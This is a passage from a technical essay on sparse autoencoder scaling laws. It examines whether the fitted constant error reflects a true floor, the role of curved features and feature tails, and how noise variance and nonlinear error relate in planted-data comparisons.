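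The constant is also sensitive to small errors in the data. Changing the middle value in the example by 0.001 shifts $U_\infty$ by about 0.007. Raising the error of the largest SAE by 0.005, as incomplete training might, increases $U_\infty$ from 0.166 to 0.192. The largest SAEs are often the least thoroughly trained. Gao and colleagues did not have time to train their 16-million-latent SAE to convergence. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometric Wall* that the largest Gemma Scope SAEs are the furthest from convergence.

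Zaher and colleagues fitted scaling laws to all 844 Gemma Scope SAEs for the activations between layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They could estimate a constant at only six of the 68 layers, because the others have SAEs of just two widths. At those six layers, they compared the formula with a constant to alternatives, including a sum of two power laws, like the true curve in the example, and a plateau that eventually falls. The formula with a constant scored best at five of the six under the Akaike information criterion, which rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters. This is weaker evidence for a floor than it seems, because in the example a formula with a constant fits a sum of two power laws almost perfectly with fewer parameters. The criterion would therefore favour the wrong formula unless the measurement errors were very small.

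The estimates of the constant and the exponent also depend on each other. At the three layers of the 2B model, the exponent is between 0.38 and 0.40 with a constant in the formula, and between 0.12 and 0.23 without one. In the example, it is 0.25 with a constant and 0.085 without one.

### Curved features

Michaud and colleagues built their model mainly to study features that are curves or surfaces instead of single directions. An SAE can keep reducing the error on such a feature by assigning it more latents. If this error falls as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of latents assigned to the feature, the total error falls with the smaller of the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$. When $\beta$ is smaller, the SAE assigns many latents to common curved features and learns few of the rare features. In one simulation with a single curved feature, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3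 million features. Neither case produces a constant error floor, and Michaud and colleagues leave open which case applies to real SAEs.

Still, error that shrinks with a small exponent $\beta$ can look constant. With one active latent per input, the distance from a point on a $D$-dimensional curved surface to its nearest latent shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/D}$, so the squared error shrinks roughly as $n^{-2/D}$. Doubling the number of latents $n$ cuts the squared error to a quarter for a circle, as in the earlier calculation, but reduces it by only 7% for a surface with 20 dimensions.

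In some of Michaud and colleagues' toy experiments, adding latents soon stopped reducing the training loss. This happened when the data varied in distance from the origin as well as in direction, and the SAEs then did not cover the feature's surface with many latents. Michaud and colleagues suggest that curved features may not cause SAEs to scale badly if real features vary in this way. The training loss includes the sparsity penalty, so its plateau isn't a direct measurement of an error floor.

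Zaher and colleagues argue that curvature causes a floor, because $k$ active latents span a flat space of at most $k$ dimensions and a curved surface bends away from any flat approximation. That explains why the error falls slowly, but it doesn't establish a floor, since an unlimited dictionary could place a latent at every point of the surface, as Gao and colleagues had noted for activations in general. Zaher and colleagues are more careful in their main text, where they don't treat the error at their largest width as the limit.

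Their experiment does show that curvature can leave a large error at practical widths. They made 150 synthetic surfaces in 128 dimensions, with varying curvature and 4 to 16 intrinsic dimensions (the number of independent directions in which a point on the surface can move). They trained TopK SAEs on them with $k=32$ and 256 to 4,096 latents. Among surfaces with at least seven intrinsic dimensions, the number of dimensions alone explained 82% of the variation in how quickly error fell with width, and curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in error at the largest width, and the number of dimensions explained 23%. The SAEs reconstructed 13 flat surfaces almost perfectly, so the remaining error on the others came from their curvature.

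In both Gemma 2 models, the fitted constant was higher at layers with greater curvature and intrinsic dimension. But the comparison covers only three layers per model, which can be ordered in six ways, so the constant would follow the same order as curvature and dimension in both models by chance about once in 36 cases. Curvature and dimension also rise together across these layers, so their effects can't be separated here.

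### The constant, the nonlinear error and the noise variance

Engels and colleagues fitted a power law plus a constant to the total error of the layer 20 SAEs, and a horizontal line to the nonlinear error. The total error levels off above this line, and they interpret the gap as linear error that would persist in very wide SAEs if both trends continued.

These extrapolations aren't independent. The nonlinear error is part of the total, so if it stays at 0.16, the total can't fall below 0.16. In the rare-feature example, the total would fall below 0.16 at about 300 million latents, so the nonlinear part would have to fall too. We can't tell which happens from SAEs with at most a million latents. The gap is also small compared with the two estimates. With the constant of 0.166 from the example, it would be 0.006, and an error of 0.001 in one SAE's measurement could erase it.

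The fitted constant, the nonlinear error and the noise variance are easy to confuse because all three are shares of the activation's variance and can be similar in size. The table compares them for planted data in which the signal, the noise and the missing features all spread evenly over the space. For such data, an SAE with unexplained variance $U$ has a nonlinear error of $U(1-U)$, the largest value allowed by the earlier minimum for the vector test. The first two rows use the feature tail from the white-noise example.

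| Planted data | Noise variance | Fitted constant | Nonlinear error at a million latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise, six spare active entries | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Noise in eight directions, with enough active entries to cover them | 0.10 | 0 | 0.07 |
| No noise, long tail of rare features | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| No noise, exact dictionary, 34 active features but an L0 of 25 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

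In the last row, the SAE has to leave out nine of 34 equally strong features on every input, whatever its width. A trained SAE would reduce this error by mixing features, as the earlier toy models with a low L0 did. If commonly used SAEs have too low an L0, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded, this error could contribute to the constants fitted on language models. It would also fit the GPT-4 law, where the constant declines as $k$ increases, though the constant would also decline with white noise.

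The published errors give a rough upper limit on white noise. At a million latents, the layer 20 SAEs leave about 22% of the variance unexplained. Even if all 60 active latents were used only to fit white noise in 3,584 dimensions, they would remove about a third of the noise, so white noise can't make up much more than a third of the variance of these activations. The true limit must be lower, since most of the active latents describe something else. The errors don't give a lower limit, because rare features, curvature or a low L0 could each produce a constant error term without noise.

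Planting noise of known size would show how well the fit recovers it. An experimenter could train SAEs on the same planted features without noise, with white noise, and with noise of equal variance confined to a few directions, using at least five widths and several values of L0. The constant fitted without noise would show how much the feature tail and the choice of L0 contribute. The increase after adding white noise would test the estimate above that 10% of noise adds about 7% to the constant. Adding white noise of known size to a language model's own activations would show how much of that noise ends up in the constant, but not what the original constant consists of.
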